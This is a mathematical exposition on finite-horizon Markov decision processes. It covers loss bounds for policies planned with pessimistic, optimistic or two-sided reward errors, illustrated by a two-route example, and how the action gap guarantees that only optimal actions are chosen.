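# Loss bounds for policies chosen under pessimistic rewards in finite-horizon decision problems, and the role of the gap between actions

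## Finite-horizon decision problems with a wrong reward function

A finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) models a series of choices that ends after a fixed number of steps. At each step, a decision maker sees the current state, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The model is standard in operations research and in reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how to find good rules for choosing actions from data. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use "planning" to mean searching for the best rule once the model is fixed.

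A planner often has only estimates of the rewards, so it chooses the policy that is best for those estimates. In the real problem, that policy may earn less reward than the best policy would, and the shortfall depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. Estimates that are never too high are easier to reason about, and much of the theory of learning from fixed datasets relies on deliberately making estimates low.

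### The decision problem and its solution

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-horizon MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a number of steps H (the horizon), transition probabilities P_h(s′|s,a), and rewards r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1. The subscript h is the step, and both P and r can change between steps. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of each action at every step and state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each step and state.

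Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value V^π_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h to step H, starting in state s and following π. The action value Q^π_h(s,a) is the same expected total when the first action is a and π chooses every later action. Since no reward exceeds 1, neither function can exceed the number of steps left, H − h + 1.

The best attainable values, V* and Q*, come from backward induction. Set V* to zero after the last step, then work from h = H down to h = 1:

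    Q*_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) · V*_{h+1}(s′)
    V*_h(s)   = max_a Q*_h(s,a)

At step H nothing follows, so the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward. One step earlier, no policy can obtain more than V*_H(s′) from the next state s′, and a single policy can obtain that much from every s′ because it can choose a different action in each. The same argument applies at each earlier step. A policy π* that takes a maximising action in every state at every step is therefore optimal from every starting point, and it need not randomise. Backward induction finds such a policy without listing all A^(SH) deterministic policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The same recursion computes the value of any given policy π if the maximum over actions is replaced by an average weighted by π's action probabilities.

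### Two routes

We use a small example throughout. The problem has three steps, and the decision maker chooses an action only at the first. Action a commits the decision maker to route a, which gives a reward of 0.6 at each of the three steps. Action b commits them to route b, which gives 0.5 at each step.

Backward induction starts at step 3, where being on route a is worth 0.6 and being on route b 0.5. At step 2 the values are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. At step 1,

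    Q*_1(start, a) = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8
    Q*_1(start, b) = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5

so V*_1(start) = 1.8 and π* takes route a. Choosing b costs 0.3, a difference known as the action gap, although the immediate rewards differ by only 0.1. The other 0.2 comes from the two later steps on the poorer route.

### Value as a weighted sum of rewards

Backward induction hides a fact that matters more than any other for what follows: the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. To bring it out, write d^π_h(s,a) for the probability that a decision maker who follows π is in state s and takes action a at step h. These visit probabilities (the literature also calls them occupancy measures) come from a forward pass. If ρ is the distribution of the first state, then

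    d^π_1(s,a)       = ρ(s) · π_1(a|s)
    d^π_{h+1}(s′,a′) = [Σ_s Σ_a d^π_h(s,a) · P_h(s′|s,a)] · π_{h+1}(a′|s′)

At every step they add up to 1. The expected reward at step h is each possible reward multiplied by the probability of collecting it, and expectations add across steps, so

    V^π_1(ρ) = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d^π_h(s,a) · r_h(s,a)

which is the formula for total expected reward in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024). In the two-route problem, a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start puts weight 0.5 on each route at each of the three steps, and its value is 3 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.65.

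The forward pass does not use the reward, so with P fixed, doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, and adding a constant c to every reward adds Hc to each value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same split for discounted problems, which have no last step and in which later rewards count for less. The first map takes the policy to its visit frequencies without using the reward, and the second, which is linear, takes those frequencies to a value.

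A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, but it is not linear in the policy's action probabilities once there are choices at more than one step, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) avoids this problem by using visit frequencies as the variables. Two different policies can have the same visit frequencies if they differ only in states that neither reaches.

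The optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward because it is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy. Within each piece, one policy stays optimal, so small changes in the reward don't change the planner's choice. Where two pieces meet, two policies tie, and the planner's choice switches when the reward crosses that boundary. For example, if the estimate for route a falls from slightly above the estimate for route b to slightly below it, the planned value hardly changes, but the true value of the chosen policy drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

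### Acting on the wrong rewards

A perturbed-reward problem has the same states, actions, horizon and transition probabilities as the true problem, but a different reward function r̃. The planner solves the perturbed problem and follows the resulting policy. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour also varies only the reward. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) measures how far given behaviour falls short of the best under each candidate reward.

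Write π̃ for the policy the planner chooses, the optimal one for r̃. Its loss, or suboptimality, is

    loss = V*_1(s) − V^π̃_1(s)

with both terms computed from the true reward r. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, define suboptimality in this way for any policy and starting state. The loss is never negative, and the planner cannot compute it, because r is what the planner lacks.

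The planner can compute the planned value, which is the value of π̃ under r̃. If no reward is wrong by more than ε, the planned and true values of any one policy differ by at most Hε. This follows from the weighted-sum formula, since the weights at each step add up to 1. Chen and colleagues prove the discounted version, in which 1/(1−γ) replaces H and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. They then extend it to the optimal values of the two problems, using the fact that two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the quantities maximised. A more general result, the simulation lemma in Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), compares one policy across two MDPs whose transition probabilities may also differ.

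None of this bounds the loss directly. Suppose the planner has swapped the rewards of the two routes, believing that a gives 0.5 and b gives 0.6. The optimal value is 1.8 in both the true and the perturbed problem, but the planner takes route b and loses 0.3. The loss compares two policies, and an error in the reward can raise the estimated value of one while lowering that of the other.

### Errors in both directions, upward and downward

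Reward errors may go in both directions, only upward or only downward. Each kind can send the planner down the wrong route:

| Rewards used | Route a, per step | Route b, per step | Planned total, a | Planned total, b | Choice | True total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.50 | a | 1.80 | 0 |
| Wrong in both directions | 0.52 | 0.58 | 1.56 | 1.74 | b | 1.50 | 0.30 |
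| Too high | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.80 | 2.10 | b | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Too low | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.35 | b | 1.50 | 0.30 |

The loss is the same in the last three rows, but the planned value gives different information in each. When the rewards are too high, the planned value is 2.10 but the chosen policy earns 1.50. The 2.10 is an upper bound on what any policy could earn, but it doesn't indicate how much the chosen policy will earn. When the rewards are too low, the planned value is 1.35 and the chosen policy still earns 1.50. Because visit probabilities are never negative, lowering rewards cannot raise a policy's value, so the planned value is a lower bound on what the chosen policy earns. This bound is one link in the chain of inequalities (the value-function sandwich) that limits the policy's true value from both sides. When the rewards have errors in both directions, the planned value guarantees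 neither bound.

Large errors can also be harmless. If the rewards on both routes are cut by 0.2, so that they appear to be 0.4 and 0.3, the planner still picks a and loses nothing. A uniform cut lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. The loss in the bottom row occurs because the cut is uneven, at 0.2 a step on the good route and 0.05 on the other.

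### Why planners have wrong rewards

The simplest cause of a wrong reward function is a shortage of data. Chen and colleagues show how bad the consequences can be in a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and no transitions, so only the rewards are uncertain. One action has mean reward 1 and the other has mean reward 0, and every observation has standard normal noise. The dataset contains N − 1 observations of the good action and one of the bad action. The good action's average is below 1 with probability 0.5, and, independently, the single observation of the bad action is at least 1 with probability at least 0.15. The natural rule of choosing the action with the higher average therefore picks the bad action with probability at least 0.075, and the expected loss is also at least 0.075, however large N is. Each average is equally likely to be too high or too low, but choosing the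 maximum favours averages that are too high.

Statisticians therefore often shift the estimates deliberately. A learner who can keep experimenting adds a bonus to actions with few observations. If the inflated estimate was wrong, trying the action will show it. When the dataset is fixed there is no such correction, and the remedy is to subtract. For a bandit with A actions, of which action a has N_a observations, Chen and colleagues use the penalty

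    b_a = √( 2 · log(4A/δ) / N_a )

where δ is the failure probability the planner will tolerate. With two actions and δ = 0.1, an action with one observation loses about 3 points and an action with a hundred loses about 0.3. Jin and colleagues describe such a penalty as the exploration bonus with its sign flipped. The resulting rewards may well be negative, which does no harm to the definitions above. A more serious qualification is that they lie below the true means only with high probability, and any guarantee that relies on their being too low holds with that probability and no more.

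Rewards may also be wrong because they come from a learned model of human judgement, as in the training of language models. Ordinary fitting does not ensure that such a model's errors all have the same sign. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) stresses that the model should be tested by the true reward of the policy optimised against it, since that policy changes the distribution on which the model has to be accurate.

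Planners who know only a range of possible rewards can also guard against the worst case. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) belongs to a line of work on minimax regret, which means choosing a policy that minimizes the largest possible loss over all the candidate rewards. Planning with a pessimistic reward takes less computation, because the planner chooses one low reward function and solves one ordinary planning problem.

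### Notation for rewards that are too low

A pessimistic reward r⁻ satisfies r⁻_h(s,a) ≤ r_h(s,a) at every step, state and action. The deficit is the difference, e_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) − r⁻_h(s,a), which is never negative. V⁻ and Q⁻ stand for values computed with r⁻ and the true transition probabilities, and π⁻ is the policy that backward induction returns when it runs on r⁻. For every policy π, linearity gives

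    V^π_1(ρ) − V⁻^π_1(ρ) = Σ_h Σ_s Σ_a d^π_h(s,a) · e_h(s,a) ≥ 0

Pessimistic rewards understate a policy's value by the expected total deficit over the steps it takes. In the bottom row of the table, this is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for route a and 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for route b.

V⁻ of π* is the value of the truly optimal policy under the low rewards r⁻, whereas V⁻ of π⁻ is the best value any policy can attain under r⁻. The two are equal only when π* is also optimal for r⁻. In the example, π* takes route a and π⁻ takes route b, so V⁻ of π* is 1.20 and V⁻ of π⁻ is 1.35. The loss uses the chosen policy's value under the true rewards, which is 1.50, so it is 1.80 − 1.50 = 0.30. Subtracting the planned value of 1.35 instead would give 0.45.

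## How much is lost by planning with rewards that are too low

Suppose that a planner solves the problem with a pessimistic reward r⁻ and then follows the resulting policy π⁻ in the real problem. The proof that limits its loss needs only three inequalities. To keep the formulas short, let V(π) and V⁻(π) be the values of a policy π under r and under r⁻, both from the same step and state. Then

    V⁻(π*) ≤ V⁻(π⁻) ≤ V(π⁻) ≤ V(π*) = V*

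The two terms on the left are planned values and the two on the right are true values. Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use these inequalities to study learners that have a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. They treat r⁻ as the reward of an "imaginary" MDP that shares its states, actions and transition probabilities with the real one.

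### The three links

Suppose the rewards in the two-route problem are too low by 0.15 a step on route a and by 0.02 a step on route b. The planner then uses rewards of 0.45 and 0.48 a step, which total 1.35 for route a and 1.44 for route b, so it chooses route b.

**V⁻(π*) ≤ V⁻(π⁻)** holds because π⁻ is optimal under r⁻ among all policies, including π*. In the example, the two values are 1.35 and 1.44.

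V⁻(π⁻) ≤ V(π⁻) because r⁻ ≤ r. Both sides use the same policy, so the two values differ only by the expected total of the deficit r − r⁻ under π⁻. In this example, that total is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so V⁻(π⁻) = 1.44 and V(π⁻) = 1.50.

Because π* is optimal under r, no policy has a higher value, so V(π⁻) ≤ V(π*). Here V(π⁻) = 1.50 and V(π*) = 1.80, so the loss is 0.30.

Only the middle link of the chain requires r⁻ ≤ r, and only at states that π⁻ reaches. But we don't know π⁻ until we have solved the planning problem, so the condition we can impose in advance is that r⁻ ≤ r everywhere.

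### From the chain to a bound

Write D(π) = V(π) − V⁻(π) for the expected total deficit along the path of π. The chain gives V(π⁻) ≥ V⁻(π*), and therefore

    loss = V* − V(π⁻) ≤ V* − V⁻(π*) = D(π*)

The loss is at most the expected total deficit along the optimal policy's path. If no deficit exceeds e_max, the loss is at most H·e_max. In the example, this bound is 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, and the true loss is 0.30.

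The bound depends only on deficits along the path of π*. If r⁻ is exact there, the loss is zero, however much r⁻ understates rewards elsewhere. The planner usually cannot compute D(π*), because π* and the deficits are unknown, but a cap on the deficits may be known.

A cap on the reward deficits also limits how good the best policy can be. For problems with discount factor γ, *Reusing Samples in Variance Reduction* (2025) proves that lowering the rewards lowers the optimal value by between 0 and the largest deficit divided by 1 − γ. With a finite horizon, the same argument puts V* between V⁻(π⁻) and V⁻(π⁻) + H·e_max. In the example, a planner who knows only that no reward is too low by more than 0.15 can conclude that V* and the true value of π⁻ both lie between 1.44 and 1.89.

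The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*. For every π,

    V(π⁻) ≥ V⁻(π⁻) ≥ V⁻(π) = V(π) − D(π)

so π⁻ earns at least what π earns, less the deficit along π's path. This helps when r⁻ badly understates the best policy but is nearly right about a close rival. Add a route c that gives 0.59 a step, with a deficit of only 0.01. The planner is then sure to earn at least 1.77 − 0.03 = 1.74, and to lose at most 0.06, even if the deficit on route a is 0.5 a step.

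### The sharper bound

The plain bound ignores the deficit along the path of π⁻. Adding and subtracting the planned values of both policies restores it:

    loss = [V(π*) − V⁻(π*)] − [V(π⁻) − V⁻(π⁻)] − [V⁻(π⁻) − V⁻(π*)]
         = D(π*) − D(π⁻) − [V⁻(π⁻) − V⁻(π*)]

This is an identity. The bracket that remains is the planned advantage of π⁻ over π*, which cannot be negative, so

    loss ≤ D(π*) − D(π⁻)

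In the example, the right-hand side is 0.45 − 0.06 = 0.39. It exceeds the loss by 0.09, which is the planned advantage of route b (1.44 − 1.35).

Jin and colleagues prove a more general identity, in which the planner's transition probabilities may also be wrong. Their error term at each step is the true reward plus the expected estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated action value. When the transition probabilities are right and the planner uses r⁻, the estimated next-state values cancel, leaving the deficit e_h(s,a). They call the sum of errors along the path of π* "intrinsic uncertainty". The sum along the chosen policy's path enters with a minus sign, and they call it "spurious correlation" because a policy can look good by chance in the data. A further term, the optimisation error, is zero or negative if the planner always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

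Since the loss is never negative, the sharper bound also implies D(π⁻) ≤ D(π*), so the policy that looks best under the low rewards never has a larger expected deficit than the truly optimal policy.

Large problems often rule out exact planning. Suppose that the planner finds a policy π̂ whose planned value is within η of the best planned value. The chain then starts with V⁻(π*) − η ≤ V⁻(π̂) and continues as before, so η is simply added to each bound:

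    loss ≤ D(π*) − D(π̂) + η ≤ D(π*) + η

Here η is a shortfall in total planned value. If backward induction takes, at every step, an action whose computed value is within ζ of the maximum, the shortfalls can add up to an η as large as Hζ over the horizon. A less exact planner may still do better. In the example, a planner that chooses route a has η = 0.09 and loses nothing, because its planning error happens to offset the error in the rewards.

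### Only uneven pessimism matters

At each step the visit probabilities add up to 1, so D(π*) cannot exceed the sum over steps of the largest deficit, and D(π⁻) cannot be less than the sum of the smallest. The sharper bound then gives

    loss ≤ Σ_h [max e_h − min e_h] ≤ H · (e_max − e_min)

where the maximum and minimum at step h run over states and actions, and e_max and e_min are the largest and smallest deficits anywhere. In the example this is 3 × (0.15 − 0.02) = 0.39, the same as the sharper bound, because the deficit is constant along each route.

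If the rewards are cut by the same amount for every state and action within a step, the cut has no spread, so the bound on the loss is zero whatever the size of the cut. The amount can differ between steps, for example 0.4 at step 1 and 0.1 afterwards.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which policy looks best when episodes differ in length. Suppose the decision maker has a third option, to stop at the start with a single reward of 1.0. Route a is still best, with a total of 1.8 over three steps. Cutting every reward by 0.5 makes route a appear to give 0.1 per step, or 0.3 in total, while stopping appears to give 0.5. The planner therefore stops and loses 0.8. A cut of c per step lowers a policy's expected total by c times its expected episode length, which favors policies with shorter episodes. Raising every reward favors longer episodes and can keep the decision maker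 in an episode it should end.

The bounds still hold in this case once the early ending is written in the H-step format, where a stopped episode moves to an end state and collects zero for the remaining steps. The planner lowered the rewards of the running steps but not those zeros, so the deficit is 0.5 in some states and 0 in the end state. The total deficit is 1.5 for route a and 0.5 for stopping, which gives a sharper bound of 1.0, against a loss of 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 from each zero would make the cut uniform again. Stopping would then appear to give 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the planner would choose route a.

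### Errors in both directions

Now let r̃ be a reward function that may be too high in some places and too low in others, but never by more than ε. Let π̃ be optimal for r̃, and write Ṽ for values under r̃. The loss splits into three parts:

    loss = [V(π*) − Ṽ(π*)] + [Ṽ(π*) − Ṽ(π̃)] + [Ṽ(π̃) − V(π̃)]
         ≤        Hε        +         0         +        Hε        = 2Hε

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̃ is optimal under r̃. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses this split for a learner that knows the reward but has estimated the transition probabilities. If the estimated value of every policy is within ε/2 of its true value, the policy with the highest estimated value loses at most ε.

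Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, prove the discounted counterpart as a helper lemma. It states that a policy that is optimal for one reward function loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the two reward functions when evaluated under the other. They need the lemma because one of their algorithms adds a small random amount to each reward so that the estimated problem has a single, clearly separated optimal policy. With n samples for each state and action, they set 1 − γ = 1/n and add at most 1/(2n²) to any reward, so the lemma limits the loss to 1/n. Because the added amounts are never negative, the spread argument would halve this bound.

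The 2Hε bound is another form of the plain bound. Subtracting ε from every entry of r̃ gives a reward that is nowhere above r, so it is pessimistic, with deficits between 0 and 2ε. When episodes have equal length, this uniform cut doesn't change which policies are optimal, so π̃ is also optimal for the lowered reward, and the plain bound gives H × 2ε. If the planner knows only one error limit for the whole problem, lowering every reward by that limit therefore leads to the same policy and the same guarantee.

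### Rewards that are too high

Let r⁺ be nowhere below r, let π⁺ be the policy that is optimal for it, and let V⁺ be the values it gives. Write U(π) = V⁺(π) − V(π) for the expected total excess along the path of π. The same three facts now produce a different chain:

    V(π⁺) ≤ V* ≤ V⁺(π*) ≤ V⁺(π⁺)

The links use, from left to right, the optimality of π* under r, the inequality r ≤ r⁺, and the optimality of π⁺ under r⁺. Subtracting V(π⁺) gives

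    loss ≤ V⁺(π⁺) − V(π⁺) = U(π⁺)

and keeping the excess on the optimal path gives the sharper form, loss ≤ U(π⁺) − U(π*).

With low rewards, the bound depends on the path of π*, which the true problem fixes before planning, whereas with high rewards it depends on the path of π⁺, which the planner chooses by maximising V(π) + U(π). Between two policies with the same true value, the planner therefore chooses the one whose value r⁺ overstates more. The sharper form of the bound confirms that U(π⁺) is never smaller than U(π*), so planning with high rewards favours policies with larger overstatements. A planner that uses low rewards maximises V(π) − D(π) instead, so it tends to avoid policies whose values are understated more.

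In the earlier table, the planner whose rewards were too high lost 0.30 although it had perfect knowledge of the optimal route. This cannot happen with a pessimistic reward, because the loss is then zero whenever D(π*) = 0.

The difference grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose 100 further routes are each worth 0.2 a step, and each route's estimate independently has a 1% chance of being wrong by 0.41 a step. If the mistakes are upward, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of these poor routes looks better than route a, in which case the planner loses 1.2. If the mistakes are downward, only a mistake on route a can mislead the planner, and the chance of that is 1%.

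### The case for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, state the asymmetry for decisions of any kind. Let f(x) be the true worth of an option x and g(x) an estimate of it. Let x* be the truly best option and x̂ the option with the highest estimate. Then

    f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min_x [ (f(x*) − f(x)) + (f(x) − g(x)) ] + max_x [ g(x) − f(x) ]

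The minimum is small if the estimate does not understate every good option by much; one such option is enough. The maximum is small only if the estimate overstates no option by much. In the two-route example with deficits of 0.15 and 0.02, the minimum is 1.80 − 1.44 = 0.36 and the maximum is −0.06, so the bound is 0.30, which equals the actual loss. Lowering all the estimates by the same amount raises the minimum and lowers the maximum equally, so pessimism can improve this bound only if it lowers some estimates more than others.

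Selective pessimism lowers reward estimates more where they are less reliable. Suppose each estimate is within a known margin w_h(s,a) of the true reward, and let W(π) be the expected total margin along the path of policy π. If the planner uses the unadjusted estimates and gets policy π̂, the three-part split bounds the loss by W(π*) + W(π̂). If it first subtracts the margin from each estimate, the deficits lie between 0 and 2w_h(s,a), and the loss is at most 2W(π*). For example, suppose each route has three steps, the optimal policy takes route a, and the margin per step is 0.05 on route a and 0.4 on route b. The loss is then at most 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 with the lowered rewards. With the unadjusted estimates, the bound is 0.15 + 1.20 = 1.35 if the planner ends up on route b.

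Subtracting margins can double the contribution of π* to the loss bound, and when the optimal path is poorly measured, 2W(π*) may be much larger than W(π*) + W(π̂). The case for pessimism is strongest where good policies are well measured and many others are not. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks are like this, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and data are too scarce to determine the value of most of them. A planner that uses its estimates without subtracting margins will then probably overestimate several bad policies and choose one of them, a pattern known as the optimizer's curse. The bound holds whether or not most tasks are like this.

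Pessimism's advantage in bandits depends on how the rules are judged. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study rules that use a fixed dataset to score each action by its estimated reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. They prove that all of these rules, whether optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, are minimax optimal, so none has the advantage in the worst case. Pessimism does better when they weight each problem by how hard it is to predict the value of the best action, so that a rule has to do well where that value is easy to predict. This agrees with the bounds above, where a single worst-case error limit gives 2Hε with or without the cut, and pessimism helps only when the bound depends on the quality of the estimates along the optimal path.

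### Pessimism about transitions

The same argument works for any source of pessimism, as long as the planned value of the chosen policy is no higher than its true value. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) learn rewards from human comparisons of pairs of trajectories and transition probabilities from recorded data. They then plan with the least favourable reward and transition models that fit the data. Their proof first uses the fact that the chosen policy is optimal under these pessimistic models, and then that the models understate its value. The loss is again at most the amount by which the models understate the value of π*, and they divide this amount into a part due to transitions and a part due to rewards.

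They also give an example in which a second source of pessimism can reduce the loss. Two actions lead to a state worth 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The planner estimates both probabilities at 0.5, then subtracts a margin of 0.4 for the better action and 0.1 for the worse. If the rewards are known, the pessimistic values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the planner takes the worse action and loses 0.4. If the rewards are also so uncertain that either state might be worth 0, both pessimistic values are 0, and the planner may break the tie in favour of the better action. This can happen because the planner's pessimism, though greater, is more even across the two actions. It understates their values by 0.7 and 0 when the rewards are known, a difference of 0.7, and by 0.8 and 0.4 when they are uncertain, a difference of 0.4.

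Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar chain for problems that never end, where a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step. They start from a nominal model and allow each transition distribution to shift by up to σ in total variation distance, which means that up to a fraction σ of the probability can move to other next states. Write ρ for the average reward in the nominal model and ρ_low for the worst average over all the permitted models. Some policy π that is optimal in the nominal model satisfies

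    ρ* − σK ≤ ρ_low(π) ≤ ρ*_low ≤ ρ*

Here K is the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can affect the reward collected before reward settles to its long-run average. The paper sets K to at least 1. The lower limit holds because moving a fraction σ of the probability changes the expected value of any function of the next state by at most σ times that function's range.

Yang and colleagues use the chain to find out when planning with the nominal model is good enough for a decision maker who cares about the worst case. The chain also bounds the loss when the planner prepares for the worst case but the nominal model turns out to be correct. The policy then earns at least ρ*_low, because the nominal model is one of the permitted models, so its loss is at most σK per step, or 0.05 when σ = 0.01 and K = 5.

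### A case that attains the bound

No smaller multiple of H·e_max bounds the loss in general, as the two routes show. If route b's reward stays at its true value of 0.5 and route a's is lowered from 0.6 to 0.499, the planner calculates totals of 1.497 for a and 1.500 for b, so it takes b and loses 0.300. The largest deficit is 0.101, so the plain bound is 0.303. With a deficit on route a closer to 0.1 but still above it, the loss stays at 0.300 and the bound can be arbitrarily close to it. The same construction works for any horizon H if route a has a true advantage of slightly less than e per step and a deficit of e.

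The deficit on route b is zero, so the sharper bound and the spread bound are also 0.303, and their constants cannot be reduced either. The bounds for other kinds of error are tight too. Lowering a by 0.051 and raising b by 0.051 gives a loss of 0.300 against 2Hε = 0.306, and raising b alone by 0.101 gives the same loss against an excess of 0.303.

In each of these cases, the true advantage of route a is just small enough for the error to overturn it. With a deficit of 0.09 on route a and none on b, the plain bound would still allow a loss of 0.27, but the planner would value a at 0.51 and b at 0.50, so it would choose a and lose nothing.

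## The gap between the best action and the next best

In the last example, the planner still chose route a because its true lead of 0.3 over route b was larger than the total deficit of 0.27. That lead is the action gap, which Wang and colleagues define for every step, state and action as

    gap_h(s,a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a)

The gap of an action a is what the decision maker loses by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The minimum gap, gap_min, is the smallest positive gap over all steps, states and actions. The two-route problem has only one choice, so its gap_min is 0.3.

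A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many gaps, so gap_min is positive if any action is suboptimal. Otherwise, gap_min is undefined and every policy is optimal. With infinitely many states, the positive gaps can get arbitrarily close to zero. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) allows for infinitely many states by defining gap_min as the infimum of the positive gaps and assuming that it is above zero.

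### Action gaps and reward gaps

The reward gap between two actions is the difference in their immediate rewards. For actions a and b in the same state, backward induction gives

    Q*_h(s,a) − Q*_h(s,b) = [r_h(s,a) − r_h(s,b)]
                            + Σ_s′ [P_h(s′|s,a) − P_h(s′|s,b)] · V*_{h+1}(s′)

The first bracket is the reward gap. The sum is the difference in future value between the two actions, and it can add to the reward gap or cancel it.

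Suppose that in a two-step problem, action x gives rewards of 1 and then 0, while action y gives 0 and then 0.99. The reward gap at the first step is 1, the largest possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the action gap, which is the difference in total reward, is only 0.01. If the planner's reward for x is 0.02 too low, it computes a total of 0.98 for x and 0.99 for y, so it chooses y. Comparing the error of 0.02 with the reward gap of 1 would wrongly suggest that the error could not change the choice.

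The action gap can also be large when the reward gap is zero. In a problem with ten steps, suppose actions u and v both give a reward of 0.5 at the first step. Action u leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps, and v leads to one that gives no reward. The reward gap is 0 and the action gap is 9. Even if the planner's rewards are too low by 0.8 at every step on u's path, its estimated total is 9.5 − 8 = 1.5 for u and at most 0.5 for v, so it still chooses u.

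When H = 1, the sum disappears because there are no future steps, and the two gaps coincide. Bandit problems have H = 1, so one notion of gap is enough for them. In longer problems, the two gaps also coincide at the last step, and at any earlier step where both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of episodes a learner needs to find an optimal policy. With one state and one step, their bound equals the known bound for bandits.

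### Ties

The definition of gap_min counts only positive gaps, because optimal actions have a gap of zero and would otherwise make the minimum zero. This also excludes ties for best, which is harmless because the decision maker loses nothing by taking either of two tied actions. A near tie, however, can make gap_min tiny. In the example, gap_min stays at 0.3 if a third route also has a reward of 0.6 per step, but falls to 0.003 if the third route's reward is 0.599 per step.

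Some results do exclude ties. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses a gap condition under which every state has a single best action that beats all the others by at least ι. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) assumes a unique optimal policy for a learner that must find it by experiment. Al-Marjani and colleagues assume only that all optimal policies have the same visit probabilities, which permits ties in states that optimal play never reaches. Without this assumption, they note, there may be no reliable algorithm that stops in finite time with an optimal policy. This is because finite data cannot distinguish an exact tie from a very small gap, and such a learner has to be right in both cases. A planner with pessimistic rewards only has to avoid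 the worse actions, without certifying anything.

### When the planner takes only optimal actions

Let D_h(s) be the expected total deficit from step h onwards when the decision maker starts in state s and follows π*. The value-function sandwich holds from any step and state, so π⁻ loses at most D_h(s) when started in state s at step h.

Suppose that D_h(s) < gap_min at every step and state. Then π⁻ takes only optimal actions. To prove this, suppose instead that π⁻ takes a suboptimal action a in state s at step h. Then

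    gap_min ≤ V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a) ≤ V*_h(s) − V^π⁻_h(s) ≤ D_h(s) < gap_min

which is impossible. The first inequality holds because a is suboptimal. The second holds because, after taking a, π⁻ cannot do better than perfect play. The third is the bound on the loss.

The condition does not limit the deficits of actions that π* doesn't take. In the two-route problem, a deficit of 0.08 a step on route a totals 0.24, which is less than 0.3. The planner estimates 1.56 for route a and at most 1.50 for route b, so it correctly chooses route a however pessimistic its rewards for route b are. A deficit of 0.15 a step on route a totals 0.45 and can reverse the choice. The planner then estimates 1.35 for route a, and it takes route b if the deficit there is less than 0.05 a step. If the deficit on route b is 0.10 a step, the planner estimates 1.20 for it and still takes route a.

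This last case shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Using the sharper bound instead of the plain one gives a weaker condition, which requires D(π*) − D(π⁻) to be less than gap_min from every step and state. A uniform cut always meets this condition because the difference is then zero.

Wang and colleagues prove exact recovery by comparing action values. If the pessimistic value of the best action is less than gap_min below its true value, that pessimistic value is still above the true value of every suboptimal action, and therefore above their pessimistic values too. This has to hold only in states that the optimal policy visits. When each of those states has a single best action, π⁻ starts in one of them and each correct action keeps it among them, so its mistakes in other states don't affect its return. The condition holds if the error at each step is below gap_min/H,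 because the errors then add up to less than gap_min.

If there are ties, checking the condition only along the path of one optimal policy may not be enough. The planner might choose a tied action that leads, with small probability, to a state where the deficits are large, and then choose a suboptimal action there. Requiring the condition at every state rules this out.

### Errors in both directions and the factor of two

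Now suppose the planner's rewards r̃ may be too high or too low by at most ε. The loss from any step and state is then at most 2Hε. The same proof, with 2Hε in place of D_h(s), shows that the planner takes only optimal actions if 2Hε < gap_min. Vaswani and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted problems. Under their condition of a single best action, the optimal policy stays the same if every reward changes by less than ι(1 − γ)/2.

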